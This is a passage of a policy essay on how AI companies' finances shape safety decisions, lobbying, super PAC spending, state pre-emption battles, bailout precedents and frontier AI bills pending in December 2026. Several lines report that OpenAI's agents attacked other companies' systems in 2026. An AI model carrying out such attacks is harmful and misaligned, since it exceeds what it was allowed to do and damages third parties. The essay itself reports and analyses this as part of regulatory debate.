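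However, a table of five companies can't establish cause. If finances had no effect on safety, Google and Meta, the two companies that could pay from their own profits, would still take the top two places in the ranking by luck one time in ten, since there are ten possible pairs of places. Even that result would be weak evidence for the theory, and they actually came third and fifth.

The cause could also run the other way, if a reputation for safety helps a lab raise money. Or both could depend on something else, such as who founded the company. Companies earn credit on the index for publishing policies and reports, but a company can write a good policy and then test its models carelessly. The financial comparison is rough because OpenAI is private and doesn't publish a schedule of obligations like Anthropic's, and because companies' positions change quickly. By the autumn of 2026, Alphabet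 and Meta were spending more cash than they generated, while Anthropic had enough to cover its next year's commitments several times over.

Rose avoided some of these problems in her airline study by comparing each airline's good years with its own bad ones. A crude version of the same test is possible for Anthropic. It dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, soon after raising $30 billion, and delayed a training run in November, the month it raised about $118 billion. It had new money both times but moved in opposite directions. The larger sum may have made waiting easier. But between the two decisions, OpenAI's agents had attacked other companies' systems, AI progress had sped up, and a close rival had cancelled a model. Anthropic had also signed its SpaceX contracts and taken on other large commitments, which should have made it less willing to wait if obligations mattered most.

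## How AI investment shapes lobbying and politics

AI labs can change their own safety policies but not the law, so companies that have committed hundreds of billions of dollars to compute have good reason to care what governments do. Economists and political scientists disagree about what these companies will ask governments for and whether they need to lobby at all.

### What companies want from government

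Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups with a lot at stake often defeat large groups whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a safety rule would cost five AI companies $1 billion each and give 200 million people benefits worth $50 each. The public would gain $10 billion and the companies would lose $5 billion, so the rule is worth having. But each company would be willing to spend $10 million to defeat the rule, while few people would give up a weekend to defend a $50 benefit.

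George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit, for example to keep competitors out. Later writers call this regulatory capture. In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), Steven Salop and David Scheffman described how a company can also profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule hurts its rivals more. Suppose a law requires outside testing of AI models. One lab already does most of this testing and would pay only another $10 million, while its rival would pay $100 million and launch its products later. If the delay shifts $50 million of profit to the first lab, that lab ends up $40 million better off.

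Such companies often have sincere allies. In an essay of the same year, Bruce Yandle called the two groups "bootleggers and Baptists", after those who gained from laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws for moral reasons, and bootleggers profited because their legal competitors had to close. A company's self-interest therefore doesn't prove that a rule is bad or that its other supporters are insincere.

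Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that business has power over governments even when it doesn't lobby. Voters blame politicians for unemployment, but politicians can't order companies to invest, so they avoid rules that might discourage investment.

A company that hasn't yet built can threaten to build elsewhere, as the railroads did in Wisconsin in the 1870s. Once it has sunk capital into buildings it can't move, it loses that threat and has more reason to lobby. The largest AI companies are in both positions, because they have already built a great deal and plan to build much more.

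### Lobbying budgets and super PACs

The biggest technology companies' combined lobbying spending passed $100 million for the first time in 2025, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Meta spent $26.29 million, more than any other company in any industry, while Amazon spent $17.89 million and Alphabet $13.10 million. These sums cover every subject the companies lobby on, not just AI. They are also tiny compared with the investments they might protect. Amazon spent about 14 cents on lobbying for every $1,000 of capital expenditure that year.

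AI companies and investors have also begun spending heavily on elections, mostly through super PACs. These American committees can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Three groups stood out before the November 2026 midterms.

| Group | Main known donors | Money raised | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, $25 million together | $80.8 million | Light regulation and one federal rulebook |
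| Public First | Anthropic, $40 million to the parent organisation; Dario Amodei, $1 million | At least $80 million | Stronger safeguards |
| Meta's committees | Meta | $65 million, of which they refunded $25 million | Friendlier state laws |

The first row comes from federal filings collected in Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of the writer Molly White's tracker. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that the network put its own total above $140 million in April. The larger figure may include pledges and money for an affiliated nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors.

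Public First's finances are harder to follow. Its super PACs had raised only $12.9 million but spent $23.3 million, according to Citation Needed, and its parent nonprofit, Public First Action, can keep its donors secret. The nonprofit announced in June that it had raised $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Anthropic (2026) gave it $20 million in February and another $20 million in July, on condition that neither gift went towards influencing elections. However, a group that receives $40 million for public education can spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns.

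Meta put $45 million into a committee to fight state AI bills, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026). Anastasakos (2026), in *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn*, reports another $20 million for a group in California, which would bring the total to $65 million. The total may be higher, because Axios counted the $65 million separately from the $45 million.

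The amount a donor has sunk into compute does not reliably predict which side it takes. Andreessen and Horowitz run a venture capital firm that mostly owns shares in other companies, not data centres. Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft have sunk far more into AI hardware but don't appear among the main donors to either super PAC network. Anthropic owes hundreds of billions of dollars for compute and funds the side that wants stricter rules.

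### What the money bought

AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats. The biggest fight was a June Democratic primary in Manhattan. One candidate, Alex Bores, had co-written New York's RAISE Act, which regulates frontier AI developers. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

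Leading the Future helped defeat Bores, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that in his victory speech Lasher rejected the support of OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies associated with the fight, and promised to regulate them. The campaign may still have discouraged other legislators from writing AI bills, since few would want $8 million spent against them, but nobody can measure that effect.

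Both networks then became more cautious. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to closely contested general election races, according to an analysis of filings in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). The most they spent on such a race was $4.8 million, from two committees in Leading the Future's network, to support Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won 51.1% to 46.7%. In Florida, the networks backed opposing candidates for one House seat, and the Republican supported by Public First lost.

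Stan (2026) notes in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races lost. Democrats won control of Congress that night, so many of those Republicans might have lost anyway. Win rates can also overstate the effect of spending. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes how cryptocurrency super PACs, the model for Leading the Future, spread small sums among candidates who were certain to win and then advertised their success.

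Some donors had already pulled back. Meta's committees returned the $25 million in July and August. Brockman and his wife had promised Leading the Future $50 million, according to Yildirim (2026) in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, but in September he told OpenAI's staff that he had no plans to give the second half. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, attributes his decision to pressure from those staff. Olson's theory treats a company as a single interest, but employees can disagree with its leaders and are expensive to replace.

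### The fight over state laws

Leading the Future's main goal is federal pre-emption, a national law that would override state laws on the same subject. Supporters of pre-emption argue that a company can't sensibly train a different model for each state, and that small companies would struggle most with fifty sets of rules. Opponents reply that Congress might abolish the states' rules and put little in their place. Many American railroads likewise came to prefer weak federal regulation to strict state laws.

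In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed that provision by 99 votes to 1. Supporters failed to revive it in a defence bill that autumn. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that kept them. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so companies still had to obey laws such as California's.

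The Senate vote suggests that a wealthy industry does not always get what it wants. Several large technology companies favoured the ban, but state officials of both parties and child-safety groups opposed it. These opponents were already organised and had concentrated interests of their own, such as state legislators who stood to lose power.

Anthropic takes a middle position in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. It opposes federal pre-emption of state AI laws unless Congress passes a law at least as strong as the one Anthropic proposes. Even then, it wants states to keep control of other issues, such as consumer protection. A company that only wanted fewer rules would have accepted a weaker national law.

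### Officials who fear losing the investment

Trump has argued against state regulation of AI almost exactly as Lindblom would have predicted. In November 2025 he wrote that AI investment was helping to make the American economy the "hottest" in the world, and that overregulation by the states threatened it. The same month Sacks, who had warned that a reversal in AI investment would risk a recession, cited a report that this investment accounted for half of economic growth.

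That figure exaggerates the economy's dependence on AI. If a company spends $10 billion on a data centre, including $6 billion on imported equipment, the project directly adds only $4 billion to GDP, because GDP excludes imports. But the figure will make a politician who believes it just as reluctant to regulate AI as if it were accurate.

AI companies and their investors were also lobbying officials, so these statements don't prove that the officials held back without being asked. Anastasakos reports that Meta, for instance, gave $5 million to Trump's White House ballroom project. Sacks was a technology investor before he joined the administration.

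California depends on AI companies for jobs and tax revenue at least as much as Washington does. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. He began his veto message by noting that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but his main objection was that the bill focused on the most expensive models and could miss dangerous smaller ones. A year later, with AI investment much higher, he signed the milder Senate Bill 53, which relies mainly on disclosure. The state's dependence on AI investment didn't prevent a law, but it may have helped make the law lighter.

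### The campaign to slow down

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter urging the American government to support an international effort to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in AI Futures' *How to pace the US frontier*). They asked for the tools to slow down, not for an immediate slowdown. Many of them presumably owned shares in their employers, so what they asked for could cost them money, although signing a letter takes little effort.

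In June, Amodei called for mandatory testing of advanced models. In September, he proposed embedding evaluators at every frontier lab, limiting the pace of AI by agreement among companies in democratic countries, and trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Altman, Hassabis and Musk supported the call to slow down.

In November, Amodei outlined a law with five elements:

- companies would have to assess the risks of their models;
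- outsiders would test the models and audit the companies;
- evaluators would work inside the labs;
- speed limits would stop AI from improving itself without adequate human control;
- the government could slow the frontier as a whole, including by blocking risky training.

Under the speed limits, a lab might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

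Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). In September he had argued that labs don't need the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, 2026). Anthropic has since delayed a training run on its own, which shows that he was partly right. But rivals can keep training their models while one lab waits, and competitors who agree to slow down together may break antitrust law. Amodei had already said that some kinds of coordination would need government support for legal reasons.

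Critics on the left also worry about capture but want the opposite remedy. Noah (2026) argues in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* that Trump is foolish to say AI needs no regulation, but he doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei called for a slower race when his company was winning it. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) adds that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale. He also points out that supervisors inside banks have influence only because the government can punish the banks.

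### Sincere support or a burden on rivals?

Amodei's law would bind Anthropic too, which is somewhat reassuring, but a company can still gain from a rule that binds it, as with the lab that had already paid for most of its testing. Whether it gains depends on how much the rule would add to its existing costs. Anthropic already has embedded evaluators, so requiring them everywhere would mainly burden its rivals. The waiting period would be a much larger burden on Anthropic, because it would last four to six times as long as the 14-day wait the company is trying voluntarily.

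The form of a limit also affects who benefits. Suppose one lab is three months ahead of another, and each must wait 90 days after reaching the same level of capability. The leader finishes waiting just as its rival starts, so it keeps its three-month lead. If the government instead stops everyone at that level, the rival catches up. A leader that cared mainly about its position would therefore support equal waiting periods and resist a fixed ceiling.

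The exemptions a lab supports can also hint at its motives for backing regulation. If every AI company had to spend $50 million a year on compliance, the cost would be about 0.06% of Anthropic's annualised revenue of $81 billion but half the revenue of a company with sales of $100 million. A lab trying to keep out small competitors would want such a rule to cover everyone. Anthropic says transparency rules should apply only to companies developing the most powerful models. This counts against the idea that it wants to crush start-ups, but the rules would still cover its serious rivals, OpenAI and Google.

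Some of Anthropic's positions fit both a principled and a commercial explanation. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, argues on security grounds for continuing to restrict exports of advanced chips to China. The restrictions also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors and cost Anthropic almost nothing.

A company's consistency over time is more revealing. In May 2023 Altman suggested to senators that the government should license powerful AI models, but OpenAI had already been lobbying European officials to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act, as *TIME* reported that June. Two years later Altman told another Senate committee that requiring approval before release would be disastrous. In March 2023, the month he incorporated xAI, Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause. Either man may have changed his mind sincerely, particularly after the attacks by OpenAI's agents in 2026. But their support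 for pacing will be more convincing if they maintain it when faced with a detailed bill.

The best evidence of Anthropic's motives for supporting regulation would be whether it still supported the same rules after falling behind its competitors, and whether its lobbyists asked for the same things in private. Accepting a law that someone else wrote, with penalties for breaking it, would also be evidence. Historians know what Richard Olney privately thought of railroad regulation because his letter survived. Until similar evidence about AI companies emerges, outsiders can judge a proposed rule more easily by what it would do than by why a company supports it.

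### Power, land, tax and chips

Companies with expensive data centres may care more about electricity than about safety rules. The $10 billion data centre from earlier earns $2 billion a year after running costs, so a six-month wait for a grid connection would cost its owner about $1 billion, and its chips would age in the meantime. A testing rule that cost $50 million to comply with would be a twentieth as expensive.

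Taxes matter on a similar scale. A 2025 budget law let companies deduct the full cost of new equipment from their taxable profits at once. On $10 billion of servers, a company paying the 21% federal rate saves $2.1 billion in the first year instead of $420 million a year for five years. At an interest rate of 8%, getting the money sooner is worth about $290 million. The law also brought in research tax breaks that the industry had spent years lobbying for, according to *The AI Election* (2026), a report by Tech Oversight, which campaigns against the big technology companies. In October 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to extend a 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI servers, data centres and grid equipment.

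The AI industry is divided over chip exports to China. Nvidia wants to sell more there, while Anthropic wants tighter limits. In late 2025, Microsoft and Amazon reportedly supported a bill giving American chip buyers priority over Chinese ones, and Nvidia opposed it. Each company's position on the bill matched its commercial interest, since Nvidia sells chips and Microsoft and Amazon need them.

Past and planned spending can also create opposite interests. A temporary ban on new data centres would hurt a company with half-finished buildings or contracts for future capacity. But it could help the owner of a finished data centre, who would face less competition and could charge higher rent. The companies fighting these bans are mostly still expanding, so their plans explain their opposition better than their sunk costs do.

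### Voters against data centres

Stan reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the day of the midterms. Tech Oversight counted 136 federal and state governors' races in which candidates or their allies ran advertisements about holding technology companies to account, compared with two advertisements mentioning Big Tech between 2020 and 2024. The group has an interest in making the issue look important, but the candidates did spend money on it. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) also credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats win.

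Leading the Future noticed. It created a separate committee to support candidates who favour data centres, which began advertising only in mid-October.

Olson's theory can explain why residents organise against data centres more readily than the public organises against AI catastrophes. A few thousand people near a proposed site may expect noise, pressure on their water supply and higher electricity bills. They know their neighbours and can all attend the same council meeting. An AI catastrophe could harm everyone, so few people have a special reason to organise against it.

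Local opposition to data centers can be expensive for the industry. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks this opposition, estimated that opponents blocked or delayed $64 billion of American projects between May 2024 and March 2025. But a delayed project may still go ahead, and a company that one county turns away can often build in another.

Stopping a data centre can make AI models safer only by making compute scarcer. The most common theme in the advertisements Tech Oversight found was that technology companies and data centres were raising living costs or corrupting politics, although some warned of AI's dangers. Companies can answer complaints about living costs without changing how they test or release models. In January 2026, for example, Microsoft promised to pay enough for electricity to cover the cost of serving its data centres, and to stop asking towns for property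 tax breaks.

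## Whether a fall in AI investment would make regulation easier

After the telecoms crash, Congress tightened corporate accounting rules while regulators loosened the rules on telecoms. A fall in AI investment could likewise make safety regulation easier or harder. The effect would depend largely on whether lenders stop funding construction, shareholders lose money or a large company fails.

### Three kinds of downturn

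A credit squeeze would hit construction first. *AI data center boom sparks fears of glut amid lending frenzy* (Callanan and Seligson, 2025) reported that data centre owners often need to replace their construction loans within three to five years, and that lenders may be less willing to lend by then. If a neocloud had to repay $8 billion and lenders would advance only $5 billion, its owners would have to find the other $3 billion or default, even if customers were using every chip. New projects would stall, but owners of finished data centres could charge more. AI progress would probably slow, but Google and Microsoft would still have plenty of money for lobbying.

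A fall in share prices would change less about AI itself if customers kept buying. Labs would keep their chips and revenue, though selling shares to raise money would be more expensive. The losses would be widespread, because about 60% of Americans own shares and eight technology companies made up 36% of the S&P 500 in March 2026, according to Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*. But people who had lost savings would mostly want rules about accounting and circular deals, not about testing models.

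Regulation can also cause share prices to fall. The Irish Times' *Are we ready for the AI bubble bursting?* (2026) linked a record drop in Taiwan's main share index to uncertainty about American data centre policy after the midterms. Politicians who see markets fall when they discuss new rules may stop discussing them.

If a neocloud failed, its chips would pass to its lenders and then to new owners, and the labs renting them might barely notice. The failure of a large lab would be more serious because its customers would lose a service, its suppliers would lose payments, and someone would have to take charge of its models. The government might then have only days to decide whether to rescue a frontier developer.

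### How a downturn could help regulators

A slowdown would give regulators more time. If a lab's compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, it grows eightfold in 18 months. If a credit squeeze stretched the doubling time to a year, compute would grow less than threefold in that period. AI progress would slow by less than compute growth, because researchers would keep finding better ways to use the chips they had.

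Weaker lobbying would probably help less, because lobbying might not fall much with investment. Amazon spends so little on lobbying compared with data centres that it could halve its investment and still keep all its lobbyists. The electricity companies still paid for an enormous campaign in 1935, six years after the stock market crash. A fall would affect super PACs more, since they depend on rich donors whose wealth is often in technology shares.

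### Policy windows

*Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), by the political scientist John Kingdon, explains why governments suddenly take up an issue, drawing on interviews with people who worked on American health and transport policy. Problems, proposals and politics mostly develop separately. A disaster draws attention to a problem, specialists refine proposals for years, and elections change what politicians will support. A policy window opens when advocates can bring all three together, and it may close within months.

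After a crash in AI investment, safety advocates would have to connect investors' losses to model testing, perhaps by showing that a lab had cut its testing to satisfy lenders. An AI accident would be much more direct evidence for their case for regulation.

In 2026, safety legislation gained support while AI investment was still growing, which fits this account. On 23 July, two members of Congress were due to introduce a bill letting the government order companies to slow or shut down dangerous models, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). OpenAI had disclosed the cyberattack by its models only days earlier. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and many other organisations wrote to Senate leaders, citing the summer's incidents and whistleblowers as reasons for binding standards.

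But attention doesn't guarantee a law. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills got through committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

A weak law can also end an opportunity to pass a stronger one. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than a bill already before Congress and feared that it would prevent stronger rules. The draft suggests that Anthropic was asking for less in private than Amodei proposed in public six weeks later.

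Kingdon's theory is better at explaining laws that have passed than at predicting new ones, because policy windows are easy to identify in hindsight. It can't predict whether a crash in AI investment would open one.

### The obsolescing bargain

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the Harvard economist Raymond Vernon described how governments gain power over investors. A mining company can demand generous terms before it digs, because it could dig in another country. Once it has paid for the mine, it can't move it, so the government can raise its taxes. Vernon called this the "obsolescing bargain". Chile, for example, took a growing share of the profits from American-owned copper mines before nationalising them in 1971.

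The $10 billion data centre described earlier earns $2 billion a year after running costs and just breaks even over its five-year life. Before construction, a rule costing $100 million a year would make the owner build elsewhere. Once the data centre was built, the owner would keep it running even if the rule cost $1.9 billion a year. So sunk capital can make a company easier to regulate, although other companies may then refuse to build.

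AI companies are less vulnerable than mining companies. Their chips become obsolete within a few years, so a government that wants modern data centres needs the owner to keep investing. In a 1987 study, Stephen Kobrin found that foreign manufacturers in developing countries did not generally lose bargaining power the way mining companies did. A lab can also copy its models' weights to another data centre and train them there. A county therefore has little power over how a lab renting space in a local data centre tests its models, though it can bargain with the data centre's owner over noise and water.

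A credit squeeze would weaken companies' threats to withhold investment, since they would have little to withhold. But it might make officials more desperate to attract investment, as Wisconsin officials were when they weakened the state's railroad law in 1876.

### How a downturn could make regulation harder

Companies that need to save money may cut safety staff early, because the work brings in little revenue. Microsoft eliminated its ethics and society team in early 2023, during a round of 10,000 job cuts, though it kept a separate Office of Responsible AI. It was also investing billions of dollars in OpenAI at the time, so it still had money and was choosing what to fund. Such cuts would also make a regulator's work harder, because it needs people inside the labs who can explain the models and report problems.

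After a crash in AI investment, less careful buyers could get chips cheaply. Leicht argues in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail* that other companies could easily absorb the computing power left by a crash, which makes a rescue less necessary. But the chips would still be running, and their new owner might have no safety team. Amateurs couldn't train a frontier model on a few second-hand chips, but a well-funded company or a foreign government might buy or rent whole data centres.

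Fear of a recession could make officials lenient with AI companies. American savings and loan associations, which took deposits and lent money for homes, got into trouble when interest rates rose around 1980. The government gave them tax breaks and relaxed the rules against risky lending at a time when their owners had little left to lose. Many then gambled on riskier loans and failed later in the decade, and the Open Markets Institute puts the cost to taxpayers at $160 billion.

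Rivalry with China would give the industry another argument for leniency. Senator Ted Cruz and President Trump have both used this argument to oppose state AI laws, with Trump warning that otherwise "China will easily catch us". It would become more persuasive if American labs were short of money while Chinese labs kept going.

People might also conclude that AI had been overhyped and needed no special rules. Leicht expects critics of a rescue to ask why such an important technology couldn't meet its revenue projections. The Open Markets Institute already argues that generative AI fails at moderately complex tasks and has little strategic value. But a technology can be a bad investment and still be dangerous. A crash in AI shares would not make old encryption any safer, for example. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the National Security Agency urged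 immediate action to upgrade encryption standards in December 2026, after disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic.

### OpenAI and the federal backstop

On 5 November 2025, Sarah Friar of OpenAI suggested a federal guarantee, which she said could "drop the cost of the financing" for AI infrastructure. According to Common Dreams, she answered "Exactly" when asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment. In a podcast released the same day, Sam Altman said he thought the government would end up as "the insurer of last resort", Gizmodo reported. Altman later said he had meant catastrophes such as a huge cyberattack, not a company running out of money.

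Friar withdrew her remark within hours. Bloomberg's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn't Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025) reported that Altman wrote the next day that OpenAI did not have or want guarantees for its data centres. According to Quartz, Sacks argued against a bailout on the grounds that America had at least five major frontier companies. That is a good reason not to rescue one lab after a bad decision, but it would be less convincing if a credit crisis threatened several labs at once.

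In January 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked OpenAI to explain when it would seek a bailout. Her office's *Warren Presses OpenAI CEO on Spending Commitments and Bailout Requests* (2026) notes that the company had asked the White House for "tax credits, loans, and other vehicles" as early as March 2025. Warren had also written to the White House in November 2025 and received no reply.

Leicht doubts that OpenAI's main aim was a rescue. A company can benefit just from seeming too big to fail, because investors feel safer and officials hesitate to withdraw support. He thinks an actual rescue is unlikely because OpenAI employs comparatively few people, mostly in California, and AI is unpopular. The carmakers, by contrast, employed many people in Michigan, a politically important state, and the government saved the aircraft maker Lockheed in 1971 because the military depended on it.

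### What past rescues demanded

Governments have mostly asked rescued companies for financial concessions. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress gave airlines a $15 billion package and barred pay rises for their executives for two years. The 2008 bank rescue banned new large severance deals for senior executives but let them collect on existing ones. The insurer AIG paid staff more than $165 million in bonuses months after its rescue.

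In 2009 regulators tested whether the 19 largest American banks could survive a deeper recession. They published the results and told ten of the banks to raise a combined $75 billion of capital. A government rescuing a lab could similarly insist on testing its models and publishing the results.

The car industry bailout is the best precedent for conditions on the product itself. The US government put about $80 billion into General Motors and Chrysler, forced out GM's chief executive and took both companies through bankruptcy. It let Fiat increase its stake in Chrysler as it met targets, one of which was to build a car in America that got 40 miles per gallon. In May 2009, GM, Chrysler and eight other carmakers also accepted stricter national fuel economy standards and agreed to drop their lawsuits against California's rules. Dependence on public money may have made GM and Chrysler more cooperative,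 but healthier carmakers signed as well, and all of them preferred one national standard to several state ones.

A government can also help a failing company without paying directly, by letting a larger rival buy it. The Open Markets Institute calls such deals covert bailouts and finds that officials often arrange them too quickly to consider competition properly. If Google or Microsoft bought a failed lab, one fewer company would be racing, which Gan's model suggests could reduce the danger. But it would also concentrate control of powerful AI. The government could demand safety conditions in return for approving the purchase, but it would need to have them ready, because rescues can be decided quickly. In 2023 regulators took only a weekend to decide to guarantee all deposits at Silicon Valley Bank.

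### Does public ownership give control?

A government that owns shares in a lab could appoint directors, demand information and block a dangerous release. But it would lose money if the lab delayed a launch, and its officials might regulate the lab less strictly than its rivals.

GM's history shows that owning a company is not enough to make it safe. The US Treasury held about 61% of GM when it emerged from bankruptcy in 2009, but chose not to manage it day to day. GM engineers had known for years that the ignition switches in some small cars could slip out of position, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags. The federal safety regulator considered but decided against a formal investigation in 2010. GM began recalling the cars in February 2014, two months after the Treasury had sold its last shares, and eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths. The problem began before the rescue,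 and there is no good evidence that officials protected GM because they owned it, but majority ownership did not help the government find the fault.

In August 2025 the US government agreed to take about 10% of the chip maker Intel. It took no board seat and promised, with limited exceptions, to vote with Intel's board. A similar stake in an AI lab would give the government a reason to want higher profits but almost no control over safety. A special share with a veto over dangerous releases and no right to profits would give it more control over safety without that financial interest, provided that the officials using the veto had expert advice and did not also have to protect the value of a public investment.

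### Measures to prepare before a crash

Negotiating safety conditions in the middle of a crisis would be difficult, but companies and governments could agree on some of them in advance.

**Loans and compute contracts.** A compute contract could let a lab postpone its minimum payments while it fixes a dangerous model. A lab with $60 million in the bank and $100 million of rent due could then afford to wait. The cloud company would have to agree and would probably charge for the risk, though a government could require such a clause whenever it guaranteed a loan. A lab that was short of cash might pretend to have found a danger, so an outside evaluator would have to confirm the danger. Lenders could also require borrowers to follow a safety policy, but they would often overlook breaches because demanding repayment might bankrupt the borrower and lose them their money.

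Congress or a state could require developers to buy insurance or set money aside for accidents. A struggling lab might stop paying its premiums, so the law would need to require payment in advance. American coal companies must guarantee that they can pay to restore the land they mine, but regulators let some of the largest back that guarantee with only their own financial strength. Three of these companies went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016 with more than $2 billion of these guarantees outstanding.

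The SEC could require listed labs to tell investors how much staff time and compute they devote to safety, and whether any contract penalises them for delaying a model. Outsiders might then notice cuts to safety work before an accident. But a lab could relabel ordinary work as safety research, and some investors might welcome the cuts. Private companies such as OpenAI would avoid most of these duties unless Congress extended the rules to them.

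If an AI lab goes bankrupt, the court tries to get as much money as possible for creditors, which could mean selling the weights of a dangerous model to the highest bidder. Congress could require that a safety regulator approve the buyer and that security stay funded until the sale. The 2025 bankruptcy of the genetic testing company 23andMe is a partial precedent. An independent ombudsman examined the risks to customers' privacy, and a nonprofit led by the company's founder later bought most of the business for $305 million. Weights are harder to protect, because an employee could defeat the whole plan by copying them before leaving. American bankruptcy law generally lets regulators keep enforcing safety laws against a bankrupt company, but a buyer may be free to abandon the lab's voluntary commitments.

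Local, state and federal governments could attach safety conditions to building permits, tax breaks and grants. For example, companies that took federal subsidies for chip factories under the 2022 CHIPS and Science Act had to agree not to expand advanced chip production in China for ten years. Such conditions bind the recipient, which may be a company that rents machines to an AI lab rather than the lab itself. That company would have to pass the conditions on in its leases. A company that dislikes the terms can also build somewhere else, especially if neighbouring states are competing for the project.

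### Bills ready in December 2026

Congress already has detailed proposals on frontier AI. Hashim and colleagues report three serious bills by early December 2026, none of which had become law.

| Bill | Lead sponsors | Who would test models | Main feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Government evaluators inside companies | Binding standards and possible limits on the pace of AI |
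| MONITOR Act | Senator Schiff | Independent organisations | A licence before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Representative Trahan | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. In June, by contrast, a draft by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte proposed overriding state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Politicians' positions changed substantially in six months without a crash.

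The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would let the regulator limit how fast a company's models improve and require meaningful human oversight, which could in effect stop AI from doing AI research entirely by itself. Its sponsors also promise civil penalties and emergency powers, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). The act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people, although a bankrupt lab could pay little of what it owed.

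Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act, though Trahan says they are still talking. Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress begins in January will have to be reintroduced.

Even if the SAFE AI Act passed quickly, it might come too late for a crash in the next year or two. Its emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take effect 18 months after signing. If the president signed it in March 2027, they would start in September 2028. The White House has separately told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026.
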